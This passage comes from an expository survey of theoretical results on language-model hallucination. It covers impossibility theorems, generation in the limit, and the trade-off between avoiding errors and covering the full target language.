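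Two models are enough to make this impossible. Suppose the training text contains only true statements about rivers. One model produces only statements about mountains, and the other only statements about lakes. Either all the mountain statements are true and all the lake statements are false, or the reverse. The training text is the same in both cases, so in at least one of the cases, any rule for choosing between the models will pick the one whose statements are all false at least half of the time.

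Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this case is rather pathological, because the training text has nothing to do with either model. Their main theorem uses a source that overlaps with both. Numbers between 0 and 1 stand for strings. One model draws uniformly from the lower half and the other uniformly from the upper half. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is valid, but only finitely many in the upper half are. The source draws half of its examples from the lower half and half from the valid numbers in the upper half. In this world the lower model never errs, but the upper model errs with probability one, because a uniform draw has zero probability of hitting finitely many points. In a second possible world, the two halves are swapped.

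The learner can tell the two worlds apart only if a number appears twice in its sample, since repeats come only from the scattered set. But Wu and colleagues make the scattered set much larger than 2*n*², so the sample has no repeats with probability at least three quarters. A sample without repeats has the same distribution in both worlds. So in at least one world, the learner has more than a one-in-three chance of picking the model that always errs.

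Learning from a finite class is always possible by a more familiar standard, which requires only a model whose total variation distance from the source is at most about three times that of the best model in the class. In the example, the truthful model is at distance 1/2 from the source and the false one at distance 1, so even the wrong choice meets this standard. The theorem depends on both models fitting the source badly, because a learner that could get within distance ε of the source would have a hallucination rate of at most ε. Large neural networks can represent far more distributions than the two in the example, so it is unclear how closely the example resembles their situation.

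### The VC-dimension remedy

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues assume prior knowledge about the facts, namely that K belongs to a known class of candidate sets. They measure the richness of this class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest group of strings that the class shatters. A class shatters a group if, for every way of dividing the group in two, some candidate set contains all of one part and none of the other.

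In the arbitrary birthday world, a group with one statement about each of the 1,000 people can be true or false in any combination. Any larger group must include two different dates for the same person, which cannot both be true, so the VC dimension is 1,000. The rule version has only 365 × 365 = 133,225 possible rules. Shattering *d* strings requires 2<sup>*d*</sup> different sets, so the dimension is at most 17, even though the register is endless.

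To rule out mere copying, Wu and colleagues also require the model to contain at least as much information as the source. They allow any measure of information, such as entropy or innovation, the probability given to strings absent from the training data. If the class has finite VC dimension *d*, a learner that is free to output any distribution can meet both demands with a sample of order

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

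The learner first discards every candidate set that lacks one of the training examples. With this much data, each remaining set very probably covers all but ε of the source's probability. The learner then picks the most informative distribution among those that would hallucinate at a rate below ε no matter which remaining set is the true one. The true set, K, is never discarded, so the chosen model's hallucination rate is below ε. The source is among the distributions considered, so the chosen model is at least as informative as the source. Wu and colleagues concede that this procedure is not computationally efficient. It also does not guarantee breadth, because a model could confine all its innovation to a small part of K.

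For some classes, the learner cannot succeed with much less data. In Wu and colleagues' example, there is one common string, which is always valid, and 2*d* rare strings, of which *d* are valid. The source nearly always produces the common string. A learner with too few examples has seen at most half of the valid rare strings, but it must match the source's innovation, so it must give some probability to unseen strings. On average, at least half of that probability goes to invalid strings. (Wu and colleagues write three quarters, but this error does not affect the order of the result.) The learner's errors arise much as they do with arbitrary facts, except that the innovation requirement replaces calibration.

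Proper learners can fail even when there are only two candidate sets. Suppose two sets of 100 strings share a single string, and the source produces only that string. A learner that must choose between the uniform distributions over the two sets has no evidence favouring either, and a wrong choice gives a hallucination rate of 99 per cent. A learner not restricted to those two distributions could avoid hallucinating by outputting only the shared string.

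### Infinitely many errors with negligible probability

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) explain why the conclusion does not follow in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

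They keep the setting of Xu and colleagues but allow each question a set of acceptable answers. They strengthen the diagonal argument by constructing one truth about which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. No program can compute this truth, because that program would have to disagree with itself. They then add a probability distribution over questions and ask how likely a random question is to get an unacceptable answer.

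An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. If the first question comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth and so on, all the questions after the twentieth together have a probability below one in a million. A model that knew only the first twenty answers could be wrong about infinitely many questions and almost never be asked one of them.

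Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training procedure, given enough data, can bring the probability of error below any target rate with arbitrarily high confidence. This holds for any ground truth and any distribution over questions. Their procedure is rote memorisation. The model stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question.

Suppose the target error rate is 1 per cent. Questions above some length make up less than half a per cent of the total. Only finitely many questions remain, and the rarest can be ignored as long as they also make up less than half a per cent. Each of the others has a positive probability, so a large enough sample will very probably contain them all. The model can then be wrong only about the long or rare questions, which together make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

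The proof requires training questions drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions the model will later face. It also requires the recorded answers to be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say it would be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. The amount of training data needed depends on the distribution. To set a sufficient amount in advance, one must know something about how long the questions are likely to be, and even then the amount grows exponentially with their length in the worst case. For example, 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 characters.

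Suzuki and colleagues show that if nothing is known about question length, no amount of training data fixed in advance is enough. For every training procedure and sample size, there is a ground truth and a distribution of questions for which the average probability of error is at least one half. The researchers do not think real models need such enormous samples, because a better procedure can use the structure of natural language.

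Suzuki and colleagues conclude that practitioners should blame hallucinations on the data or the algorithm, including the computation it needs, and not on an innate limit derived from the diagonal argument. This is a good reply to the diagonal argument, but blaming the data is a broad explanation. The memorising model succeeds only once the sample contains nearly every likely question, when the missing mass is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns samples that have not reached that point. Suzuki and colleagues set that theorem aside, misreading it as a result about training data that differ from the real-world distribution. Kalai and Vempala draw the training documents from the same distribution that they use to judge calibration.

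Bowen Xu accepts the positive result for cases where training and test questions match, but argues that a system working in an open world will meet situations its past data do not represent. His argument is a general one about induction and does not give an error rate either.

### Existence, rate and guarantee

The claim that hallucination is inevitable can mean that some error exists, that errors occur at a substantial rate, or that no learner can guarantee a low rate. The diagonal argument proves that some error exists when the truth is chosen to contradict the model. Kalai and Vempala prove a minimum error rate for calibrated models when the world is drawn at random. The two-hypothesis theorem of Wu and colleagues shows that no proper learner can guarantee a low rate, and Suzuki and colleagues show that no sample size fixed in advance can guarantee one.

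Proving that hallucinations exist implies very little about their rate, which could still be one in a trillion. The lack of a guarantee doesn't determine the rate in any particular world either, because the world in which a learner fails can change with the learner and the sample size. In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, a large enough sample from any one world would contain repeats, from which the learner could tell which model to choose. To derive a rate from the lack of a guarantee, a proof needs an assumption about which worlds are likely, such as Kalai and Vempala's random world or the coin toss in the ranking example.

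## A learner whose errors eventually stop (2024)

In Gold's game, the learner must identify the language. In April 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept the game but required the learner only to produce new strings from the language, and proved that it can always succeed. Their theorem requires no assumptions about calibration or how the examples are sampled, and it holds even if the adversary shows them in the worst possible order.

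### The game and the theorem

As in Gold's game, the adversary picks K from a known list of candidates *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, and eventually shows every string of K. After each example, the learner outputs a string that should belong to K and not have appeared yet. Nobody tells the learner whether its string was right.

The list can be infinite as long as it is countable. Each language on it must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. The list could contain every infinite context-free language, for instance. The learner can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but not whether it belongs to K, because it is not told which candidate is K.

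Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm generates in the limit for every countable list of languages, whichever language K on the list is the target and whatever order the examples come in. From some finite step on, all its outputs are valid and new, so it makes only finitely many errors.

### Two simpler strategies

Sometimes a learner can tell from the examples alone that certain new strings belong to K. Suppose every candidate is an infinite arithmetic progression of whole numbers, and the learner has seen 7 and 10. Whichever progression K is, it must also contain 13, 16, 19 and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the set of strings that appear in every candidate that fits the examples the closure of the examples. A learner that outputs new strings from the closure never makes an error.

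However, the closure may contain nothing new. In another of their examples, each candidate is a progression together with an arbitrary finite set of stray numbers. Any finite sample might consist entirely of strays, so no unseen number is certain to be in K. A learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers it has seen and adding the gap between them to the larger one. Once all the strays and two larger members of the progression have appeared, the result is always in K.

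That trick works only for this collection. A more general strategy is to go through the list in order, generating from each candidate until an example contradicts it. But this runs into the same obstacle as identification. If a candidate ahead of K contains all of K plus other strings, no example will ever contradict it, so the learner will stay on it and may keep producing invalid strings.

### Critical languages

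Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this problem by preferring smaller candidates. A candidate is consistent if it contains all the examples. If one consistent candidate lies inside another, generating from the inner one is safer because its strings belong to both. The safest choice would be a consistent candidate with no other consistent candidate inside it, but an infinite list may contain smaller and smaller ones without end.

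The algorithm therefore compares each candidate only with those ahead of it on the list. A candidate is critical if it is consistent and contained in every consistent candidate ahead of it, so the critical candidates form a nested chain, each containing the next. At step *t*, the algorithm looks at the first *t* candidates, finds the critical ones and outputs a new string from the last of them.

Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list. If one of them lacks some string of K, the adversary must eventually show that string, which rules the candidate out. Once all such candidates have been ruled out, every consistent candidate before K contains all of K, so K is critical from then on.

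Once the learner has also reached step *z*, K is among the candidates it considers. The last critical language is then either K itself or one further along the chain, which lies inside K, so every output is valid.

### Six steps of the algorithm

In the following example, *L*₁ contains all positive integers, *L*₂ the multiples of 3, *L*₃ the even numbers and *L*₄ the multiples of 4. *L*₅ contains the even numbers except 10, *L*₆ the even numbers except 20, *L*₇ the even numbers except 30, and so on. The adversary has chosen the even numbers, so K is *L*₃. At each step, the learner finds the last critical language and outputs the smallest number in it that neither player has named.

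| Step | Example shown | Critical languages | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | *L*₁ | 1 | no |
| 2 | 24 | *L*₁, *L*₂ | 3 | no |
| 3 | 36 | *L*₁, *L*₂ | 6 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | *L*₁, *L*₃, *L*₄ | 8 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | *L*₁, *L*₃, *L*₅ | 14 | yes |
| 6 | 10 | *L*₁, *L*₃, *L*₆ | 16 | yes |

At step 3, the even numbers are consistent with the examples but not critical, because they do not all lie within the multiples of 3. The learner still generates from the wrong language, so its output is valid only by luck. The 4 shown at step 4 rules out the multiples of 3, so K is critical from then on and the learner can no longer err.

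The learner never identifies K in this game, though, and moves forever from one proper subset of K to another. By step *t*, it has considered *t* − 4 candidates that each leave out one multiple of 10. The first five examples are not multiples of 10, so the adversary can have shown at most *t* − 5 multiples of 10. At least one of those *t* − 4 candidates is therefore always consistent with the examples, and the first such candidate is critical and comes after *L*₃.

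The theorem does not contradict Gold and Angluin, because a learner that only has to generate strings can safely use a guess that is too small, even though the same guess would be wrong if the learner had to name K. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei note that on many simple lists the algorithm's chosen language equals K at only finitely many steps.

### What the learner must be able to check

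To find the critical languages, the learner must know whether one candidate contains another. The version above therefore needs an oracle that correctly answers subset queries of the form "is *L*ᵢ contained in *L*ⱼ?". For infinite languages, checking finitely many strings cannot in general answer such a query.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second version needs only membership queries, such as "does this string belong to *L*ᵢ?". It numbers all possible strings and tests containment on only the first *m*. If the last candidate that passes as critical contains no new string among those *m*, the learner increases *m* and tests again. A larger *m* can rule out a candidate that passed only because too few strings were tested. In their example, the fifth candidate passes the test on the first 12 strings but fails when the learner reaches string 14, so the learner goes back to the third.

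The search at each step *t* always ends. Increasing *m* can only remove candidates from the chain, so the learner's choice changes fewer than *t* times, and the language it settles on is infinite and must contain a new string. The learner's outputs also eventually all belong to K. Once K is critical, it passes the test for every *m*, so the part of the chosen language that the learner has examined lies inside K, even if the rest does not.

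The membership version also extends to prompts, where the output must begin with a string that the adversary supplies. This extension works if every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. If the adversary only has to ensure that K contains some new continuation, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs a further oracle that determines whether a candidate lies inside a given regular language. A program can determine this for context-free languages, so the further oracle isn't needed for them.

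### No deadline and no signal

The theorem gives no time by which the errors will stop. In the example above, the adversary could have shown only multiples of 6 for the first million steps. The multiples of 3 would have remained consistent with the examples, and the learner would have kept outputting odd numbers.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, give a different algorithm that removes this dependence on the order of examples. It goes through the first *t* candidates and keeps the intersection of those it has accepted so far. It accepts a consistent candidate only if the intersection stays infinite, then outputs a new string from the final intersection. If it had seen only multiples of 6, it would intersect the multiples of 3 with the even numbers and generate multiples of 6, which are valid whichever of the two is K.

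In general, the number of distinct examples this algorithm needs depends on K and the list, but not on the order. For the even numbers in the example, three are enough. Li, Raman and Tewari independently reached a similar result in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024). The learner still cannot calculate how many examples it needs, because it does not know which candidate is K.

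The better guarantee also requires a stronger oracle, which can determine whether the intersection of several candidates is infinite. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no algorithm using only membership queries can give such a guarantee for all lists, even if each list has just two languages.

For finite lists of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan do give a number of examples, which the learner can know in advance, after which its errors stop. Some groups of candidates may have only finitely many strings in common. If the largest such finite intersection has *m* strings, then *m* + 1 distinct examples are enough. The candidates that fit all these examples share at least *m* + 1 strings, so they share infinitely many, and the learner can safely generate from their intersection. Charikar and Pabbaraju point out that the algorithm uses only membership queries but must be told at the start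 whether all the candidates on the list share infinitely many strings and, if not, what *m* is.

For infinite lists, the learner may never know that its errors have stopped. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and, for each *i*, the set of all positive integers except *i*. After any finite number of examples, every unseen number might be the one that K leaves out, so the learner can never be certain that its next output is valid. Velegkas uses this collection to show that a learner that names an infinite set of possible outputs at each step, instead of one string, must keep changing that set forever. If the set stopped changing, the adversary could choose a K that leaves out one of its numbers.

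### Knowing the list of candidates

The learner must also be given a countable list of languages that contains K. This is a weak condition for formal grammars, since every grammar is a finite text and all finite texts can be numbered. It is much stronger for arbitrary facts, because an endless register of people with arbitrary birthdays has uncountably many possible versions, and no countable list contains them all.

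Generation in the limit is impossible for that collection. On every second step, the adversary can reveal that the person the learner has just named was born on a different day. It can use the remaining steps to work through everyone else on the register, so the learner makes infinitely many errors. The learner can succeed on the rule version of the register because it has only finitely many candidates.

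### How the algorithm loses breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes errors at first because it generates too broadly, from candidates that contain strings outside K, which they compare to hallucination. Later it may restrict itself to smaller and smaller parts of K, which they compare to mode collapse. The algorithm can never determine whether it is already inside K, so it keeps moving down the chain whenever a smaller critical language becomes available.

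This loses little in the six-step example, since each language chosen from step 5 onwards lacks only one even number. With some other lists, the loss is severe. Let K, the first language on the list, be the set of all positive integers. For each *n*, let a later candidate contain the numbers from 1 to *n* and all the powers of two. The adversary counts upwards from 1 and shows each number twice, which gives the learner time to reach the relevant candidates.

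When the adversary has counted to 100, the last critical language contains the numbers from 1 to 100 and the powers of two, so its only unseen numbers are the powers of two from 128 onwards. The same happens at every stage, so the learner produces only powers of two. All its outputs are valid, but they include only 19 of the first million positive integers. Kleinberg and Wei describe this kind of failure more generally, noting that the algorithm's outputs can have zero density in K, which means that their share of the first *N* strings of K approaches zero as *N* grows.

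Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, with subset queries, the algorithm eventually generates from all of K, with no loss of breadth, whenever the collection is identifiable. In such a collection, K has a tell-tale, a finite set of examples that rules out every candidate strictly inside K. Once the adversary has shown the whole tell-tale, the chain ends at K. If the list in the six-step example had contained only sets of multiples, the number 2 would have been a tell-tale for the even numbers, and the learner would have generated from the full set of even numbers starting at step 5.

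The algorithm in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof gives up breadth so that its output eventually contains only valid strings. They left open whether every algorithm that generates in the limit must do the same. By the end of 2024, two groups had proved that, for many collections of languages, no algorithm can both eventually avoid all errors and cover the whole language.

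## Why covering every valid string forces errors (late 2024)

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner outputs one string at a time, so at each step it covers only a tiny part of K. Kalavasis and colleagues instead have the learner output a distribution over strings, as language model training does. They proved that for many collections of languages, no learner in a very broad class can always end up with a distribution that covers all of K and nothing else.

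### Consistency and breadth under random sampling

K is again an infinite language on a countable list of candidates, and the learner can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate. The training set *S*ₙ now consists of *n* independent random draws from a source, instead of examples chosen by an adversary. The source's support is exactly K, so it never produces an invalid string and gives every valid string a nonzero probability. The learner uses *S*ₙ to compute a generator *G*ₙ, a program that outputs a random string each time it runs.

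The learner is consistent if, for every K on the list and every such source,

$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{supp}(G_n)\subseteq K\setminus S_n\big]\to 1$$

as *n* grows, where $K\setminus S_n$ is the part of K that the learner has not seen. It has breadth if, under the same conditions,

$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{supp}(G_n)\supseteq K\setminus S_n\big]\to 1.$$

A learner with both consistency and breadth produces a generator whose support, with probability approaching one, is exactly the unseen part of K. The ban on repeating training strings prevents a learner from achieving consistency by copying them. The ban makes no difference to a learner with breadth, because its generator could include the training strings by outputting one of them half of the time, or exclude them by resampling until it produces a new string.

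A learner can easily have either consistency or breadth alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is consistent for every countable list, and a generator that can output every possible string has breadth for any K. The main theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is that no learner can have both properties if the list is not identifiable in Gold's sense and a program can determine which strings the learner's generators can output.

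The difficulty appears in the collection that contains the set of all positive integers and, for each *i*, the set of all positive integers except *i*. A learner that always allows every positive integer has breadth, but it can wrongly output 7 if K leaves out 7. Another learner might leave out only the smallest number it has not yet seen. If K leaves out 7, this learner succeeds completely once the numbers 1 to 6 have appeared, because 7 is then the smallest unseen number and remains so. But if K contains all the positive integers, the learner always leaves out one valid number. By the theorem, every other strategy of this kind also fails for at least one candidate.

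### How such a generator would identify the language

The proof shows that a generator with both properties would reveal which strings are invalid, which valid examples alone cannot do. If K leaves out 7, the learner never sees a 7, but it can never tell whether 7 is invalid or just hasn't come up yet. But if the generator's support is exactly the unseen part of K, and 7 is neither in that support nor among the examples, then 7 is not in K. Anyone who can check the generator's support can therefore label every string as valid or invalid without any negative examples.

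In Gold's game, where an adversary chooses the order of the examples, this gives a method for identifying K. At each step *t*, the method does the following:

1. It trains the generator on the examples shown so far.
2. It takes the first *t* strings from a fixed list of all possible strings. It labels a string valid if the string is among the examples or the generator can output it, and invalid otherwise.
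3. It guesses the first candidate that fits all *t* labels.

From some finite point on, the generator's support is correct, and so are all the labels. The third step is Gold's method for learning from labelled strings, so the guess eventually becomes K and never changes again. But no method can identify every language in a non-identifiable collection, so no learner can produce such generators for all of them.

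Random sampling requires a further argument, because a task that is impossible when an adversary chooses the examples may be possible when they are drawn at random. In classification, for instance, an adversary can forever cause errors by a learner trying to find the point on a line that separates two classes, but a learner given random points soon finds roughly where the boundary lies.

Most of the argument comes from Angluin's 1988 result that, for any learner, some source makes it fail with probability at least one third. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthen this by showing that, with at least the same probability, the learner names a wrong language infinitely often. The probability of error could still shrink to zero. For example, suppose a learner errs with probability 1/*n* after *n* examples, independently each time. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the learner will almost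 surely err infinitely often, yet its probability of error after a million examples is only one in a million.

A majority vote closes this gap. Suppose that for every source, a learner's probability of error eventually stayed below one half by some margin. One could split *n* examples into about *n*/log *n* batches, run the learner on each batch and take the most common answer. The vote's probability of error would fall fast enough that its sum over all sample sizes would be finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the vote would then almost surely make only finitely many errors, which contradicts the strengthened version of Angluin's result. So every learner has some source for which its probability of naming a wrong language keeps returning to one half or close to it, however large the sample.

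With enough examples, the identification method fails only when the generator's support is wrong, so the probability of a wrong support also keeps returning to about one half. But the support may be wrong by only one string, either an invalid string the generator can output or a valid string it cannot, and the proof does not determine which kind of error occurs or how probable the string is.

### Deciding what a generator can output

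The identification method has to check whether the generator can output a given string, which no program can do for every possible generator. A generator could, for example, run some other program and output a certain string only if that program finishes, so checking for the string would amount to solving the halting problem. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to generators whose support is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly determine whether the generator can output any given string. This program only has to exist, and the generator's developers and users don't need to have it.

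All generators that produce text token by token satisfy this condition, as long as the computation of each token eventually ends. Such a generator can output a string exactly when each token, including the end marker, has nonzero probability given the tokens before it, so one can check the string token by token.

Each step can involve random choices, but a computation that always ends can use only a limited number of random bits on a given input, so one can try every combination of bits and see whether any leads to the right token. The generator as a whole might sometimes run forever without finishing a string, but checking a string of 50 tokens still requires only 51 steps.

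This class of generators includes current language models and systems in which a model calls other models or a code interpreter before choosing its next token. It also includes sampling methods such as top-*p*, which discard the least likely tokens at each step. These methods matter because a standard language model without a cut-off can output every string, so it is trivially inconsistent. With a cut-off, its support could in principle match K. The theorem rules out any combination of training method and cut-off that would achieve this for every language in a non-identifiable collection.

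### Learning rates

With random examples, one can also ask how fast a learner improves. Kalavasis and colleagues use a framework called universal rates, which Bousquet, Hanneke and others introduced in 2021 for classification. A learner achieves the rate *R*(*n*) if, for every source, there are positive constants *C* and *c* such that

$$\Pr[\text{the learner fails after } n \text{ examples}]\;\le\; C\cdot R(cn)\quad\text{for every } n.$$

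Consistent generation without breadth has an exponential rate, *R*(*n*) = *e*<sup>−*n*</sup>, for every countable collection. Generation with breadth from an identifiable collection has an almost exponential rate, meaning that a learner can achieve *e*<sup>−*g*(*n*)</sup> for any function *g* that grows more slowly than *n*, such as *n*/log *n*. If the collection is not identifiable, no learner with decidable support achieves any rate for generation with breadth, because for some source its probability of failure does not approach zero.

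For all but trivial collections, no learner can do better than an exponential rate, because the sample may be uninformative. Suppose two candidates share a single string, and under either candidate the source produces that string half the time. With probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, all *n* examples are copies of the shared string. The learner then has no evidence about which candidate is K, and any new string it outputs is invalid under at least one of them.

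Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves the exponential rate without modification. In the six-step example of the previous section, K was the set of even numbers, and the only obstacle ahead of it on the list was the set of multiples of 3. The algorithm cannot err once it has seen at least three examples, one of which is not a multiple of 3. If a fraction *q* of the source's output consists of such numbers, the probability that none has appeared after *n* examples is

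$$(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn}.$$

In general, the algorithm must receive a finite set of strings that rules out every earlier candidate missing part of K, and the rarest of these strings determines how fast it works.

The constants therefore must depend on the source. If *q* is one half, 20 examples reduce the probability of failure to less than one in a million. If *q* is one in a million, the same reduction takes about 14 million examples. Both learning curves are exponential, but no pair of constants covers every source, because *q* can be arbitrarily small. A developer who knows only that the rate is exponential cannot work out how much data is enough.

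The slightly slower rate for breadth has a similar cause. To identify K, the learner runs many copies of an identification method on separate batches of examples and takes a vote. The learner doesn't know how large a batch must be for the method to succeed most of the time, so it must increase the batch size as the sample grows. The number of votes therefore grows more slowly than *n*. A learner that can ask whether one candidate contains another achieves the full exponential rate.

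### Removing the condition on generators

Kalavasis and colleagues left open whether their theorem also applied to generators with undecidable support. Charikar and Pabbaraju, working independently on the same trade-off, constructed a countable collection of regular languages for which no generator, including those with undecidable support, can avoid errors and still cover the target language. This holds even under a definition of coverage weaker than breadth.

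By the end of 2024, both groups had extended this result from one collection to a full characterisation of which collections allow breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, proved that a learner in Gold's game can achieve both consistency and breadth for a countable collection if and only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, which requires every language to have a tell-tale. If the condition fails, no generator can achieve both, even one that no program could implement.

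The proof extends the argument Gold used for his chain of finite languages. If a collection fails Angluin's condition, it includes some language L∞ with no tell-tale, meaning that for every finite set of strings from L∞, another candidate contains the whole set but lies strictly inside L∞. The adversary starts with one string of L∞ and picks a smaller candidate, L1, that contains it. The adversary then shows the generator the strings of L1 until the generator's support is exactly the unseen part of L1. If this never happens, the generator fails on L1.

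If the generator does match the first smaller candidate, the adversary shows the next unused string of L∞. It then picks another smaller candidate, L2, that contains everything shown so far, and waits for the generator to match L2. If every stage ends, the adversary eventually shows all of L∞, but the generator matches a smaller language at the end of each stage, so the learner fails on L∞ infinitely often. For example, in the collection of positive integers with at most one number missing, the adversary holds back 1 until the generator can no longer output it, then shows 1 and holds back another number. The argument never requires computing the generator's support, so it holds whether or not the support is decidable.

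The argument uses only one fact about breadth, which is that a generator cannot match two different languages at the same time, so it applies to any goal that a generator can meet for only one language at a time. One such goal is for a model to eventually have a lower hallucination rate measured against K than against any other candidate. Another is for it to eventually have a lower perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on K than on any other candidate. If the collection fails Angluin's condition, no learner can guarantee either goal.

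For random samples, Kalavasis and colleagues only sketch how to remove the condition from the result that no rate is possible. They also state that the rate is exactly exponential for all identifiable collections, but their first paper proves this only in special cases, such as when the learner can query whether one candidate contains another.

### Weaker forms of breadth

A generator lacks breadth if it misses even one string, so the impossibility might come from an unreasonably strict definition. Both groups tested this with weaker definitions.

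A generator has approximate breadth if it can output all but finitely many strings of K and no invalid strings. The learner that leaves out the smallest unseen integer achieves this for every candidate in its collection, because once its errors stop, it omits at most one valid number.

Unambiguous generation allows both errors and omissions, as long as the support is closer to K than to any other candidate. The distance between two sets is the number of strings in exactly one of them. Suppose the candidates are the even numbers and the odd numbers, and K is the even numbers. A generator that can output 1 and every even number except 2 is at distance two from K and infinitely far from the odd numbers, so it generates unambiguously.

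Charikar and Pabbaraju proposed a third definition, exhaustive generation, in which the learner may at some point stop reading examples and keep generating forever. The strings it has read, has already generated and will later generate must together make up all of K. Their final version also allows the learner to generate finitely many invalid strings.

Unambiguous generation is exactly as hard as full breadth, because a support cannot be closest to two languages. Approximate breadth and exhaustive generation are easier, and are possible exactly when the collection satisfies a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Each language still needs a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its own strings. But another language in the collection may now contain the whole tell-tale and be a proper subset of the first, as long as it lacks only finitely many of the first language's strings. When this condition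 holds, the version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm that uses subset queries achieves approximate breadth if it is allowed to output every unseen string of its chosen language.

The collection of all sets of positive integers with at most one number missing satisfies the weak condition but not the original one. Velegkas's collection, which consists of the set of all integers and the sets of integers from −*i* upwards, satisfies neither, because every finite set of integers fits inside a candidate that lacks infinitely many others. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the regular languages also fail the weak condition. For example, the set of all strings of the letters *a* and *b* is a regular language. Any finite set of these strings, combined with all the strings of even length, is also a regular language, but it lacks infinitely many strings of odd length. So no learner can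 guarantee error-free generation for the regular languages, even if it is allowed to leave out finitely many valid strings.

Approximate breadth is harder still if the learner must also be stable, meaning that the support of its generator, with the training strings included, eventually stops changing. Kalavasis and colleagues compare stability to practical methods such as early stopping, which reduce or end the changes to a model late in training. A learner that achieves consistency and full breadth is stable because its support reaches K and stays there. The learner that leaves out the smallest unseen integer is not stable, because if K contains all the positive integers, each number it leaves out eventually appears in the training data and it has to leave out another.

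With stability, approximate breadth requires Angluin's full condition, just as exact breadth does. The table shows which collections make each goal possible. "Identifiable" means the collection satisfies the full condition.

| Goal for the generator's support | Without stability | With stability |
|---|---|---|
| No invalid strings and no omissions (exact breadth) | identifiable | identifiable |
| Closer to K than to any rival (unambiguous generation) | identifiable | identifiable |
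| No invalid strings, finitely many omissions (approximate breadth) | weak condition | identifiable |
| Finitely many invalid strings, no omissions | weak condition | weak condition |
| No invalid strings, infinitely many valid ones | every countable collection | not every collection; exact condition unknown |

Errors and omissions are no longer interchangeable when the learner must be stable. In the collection of all sets that contain every positive integer except at most one, a learner that always allows every positive integer is stable, covers all of K and can output at most one invalid number. But Velegkas showed that no stable learner can guarantee that its support will contain infinitely many valid numbers and no invalid ones.

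### Which collections the theorem covers

A learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for any finite list of languages, because every finite list is identifiable. It can also do so for the rule version of the birthday world. The families of regular and context-free languages are not identifiable, so the impossibility applies to both.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that the trade-off is largely unavoidable, because regular languages fail even the weak condition and human languages are far more complex. As Johnson stressed about Gold's theorem, however, the difficulty depends on which languages a learner must treat as possible at the start, not on complexity alone. A learner that could rule out enough candidates in advance would be left with an identifiable collection, even if the remaining languages were extremely complex. Nobody has shown which collection best represents the languages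 a language model must treat as possible.

The theorem also requires infinite languages, and so strings of unlimited length. If strings have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and every collection of candidate languages is identifiable. Bowen Xu raised a similar objection to the diagonal argument. The objection to this theorem has limited practical force, because a learner might still need to see almost every valid string to identify K, and the number of possible strings is enormous even at modest lengths. But it does mean that whether a real system can identify K depends on how much data it has, which a theorem about the limit of infinite data does not address.

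The source of the training text must also contain no errors, give some probability to every string in K and produce each example independently. These are strong conditions, and real text meets none of them exactly. Assuming error-free text only makes the impossibility more convincing. The second condition is harder to interpret for factual claims, because many true statements may have no chance of appearing in a model's training text. The absence of prompts matters less, and Kalavasis and colleagues note that most of their results extend to generators that must continue a given text.

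The result also concerns the worst case over languages. In the integer example, the learner that leaves out the smallest unseen number achieves consistency and breadth for every candidate except one. A learner that fails on some language in a collection may therefore still succeed on the one it is trained on, though it cannot determine this in advance.

The theorem concerns only the support, so it sets no minimum hallucination rate. Kalavasis and colleagues pose as an open problem how much of the source's probability a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate. They cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained GPT models on text from invented context-free grammars and measured the accuracy and diversity of the output. They see these experiments as an encouraging sign that real models can balance imperfect consistency with imperfect breadth.

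## How much coverage is possible without errors or with few (2025–2026)

In the impossibility theorems of 2024, breadth requires a generator to produce every valid string, or nearly every one. Even approximate breadth allows only finitely many omissions, so a generator that leaves out every tenth valid string fails. In April 2025, Kleinberg and Wei asked what fraction of K a learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game can produce if its errors must eventually stop. By November they had proved that the answer is one half for every countable list of candidates.

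### Measuring coverage by density

Put the strings of K in a fixed order *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃ and so on, for example from the most common to the least. The density of a set *A* in K is the share of the first *N* strings of K that belong to *A*, as *N* grows. This share may never settle on one value, so Kleinberg and Wei use two measures. The lower density is

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{|A\cap\{k_1,\dots,k_N\}|}{N},$$

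which is roughly the lowest value to which the share keeps returning. The upper density replaces lim inf with lim sup and is roughly the highest such value.

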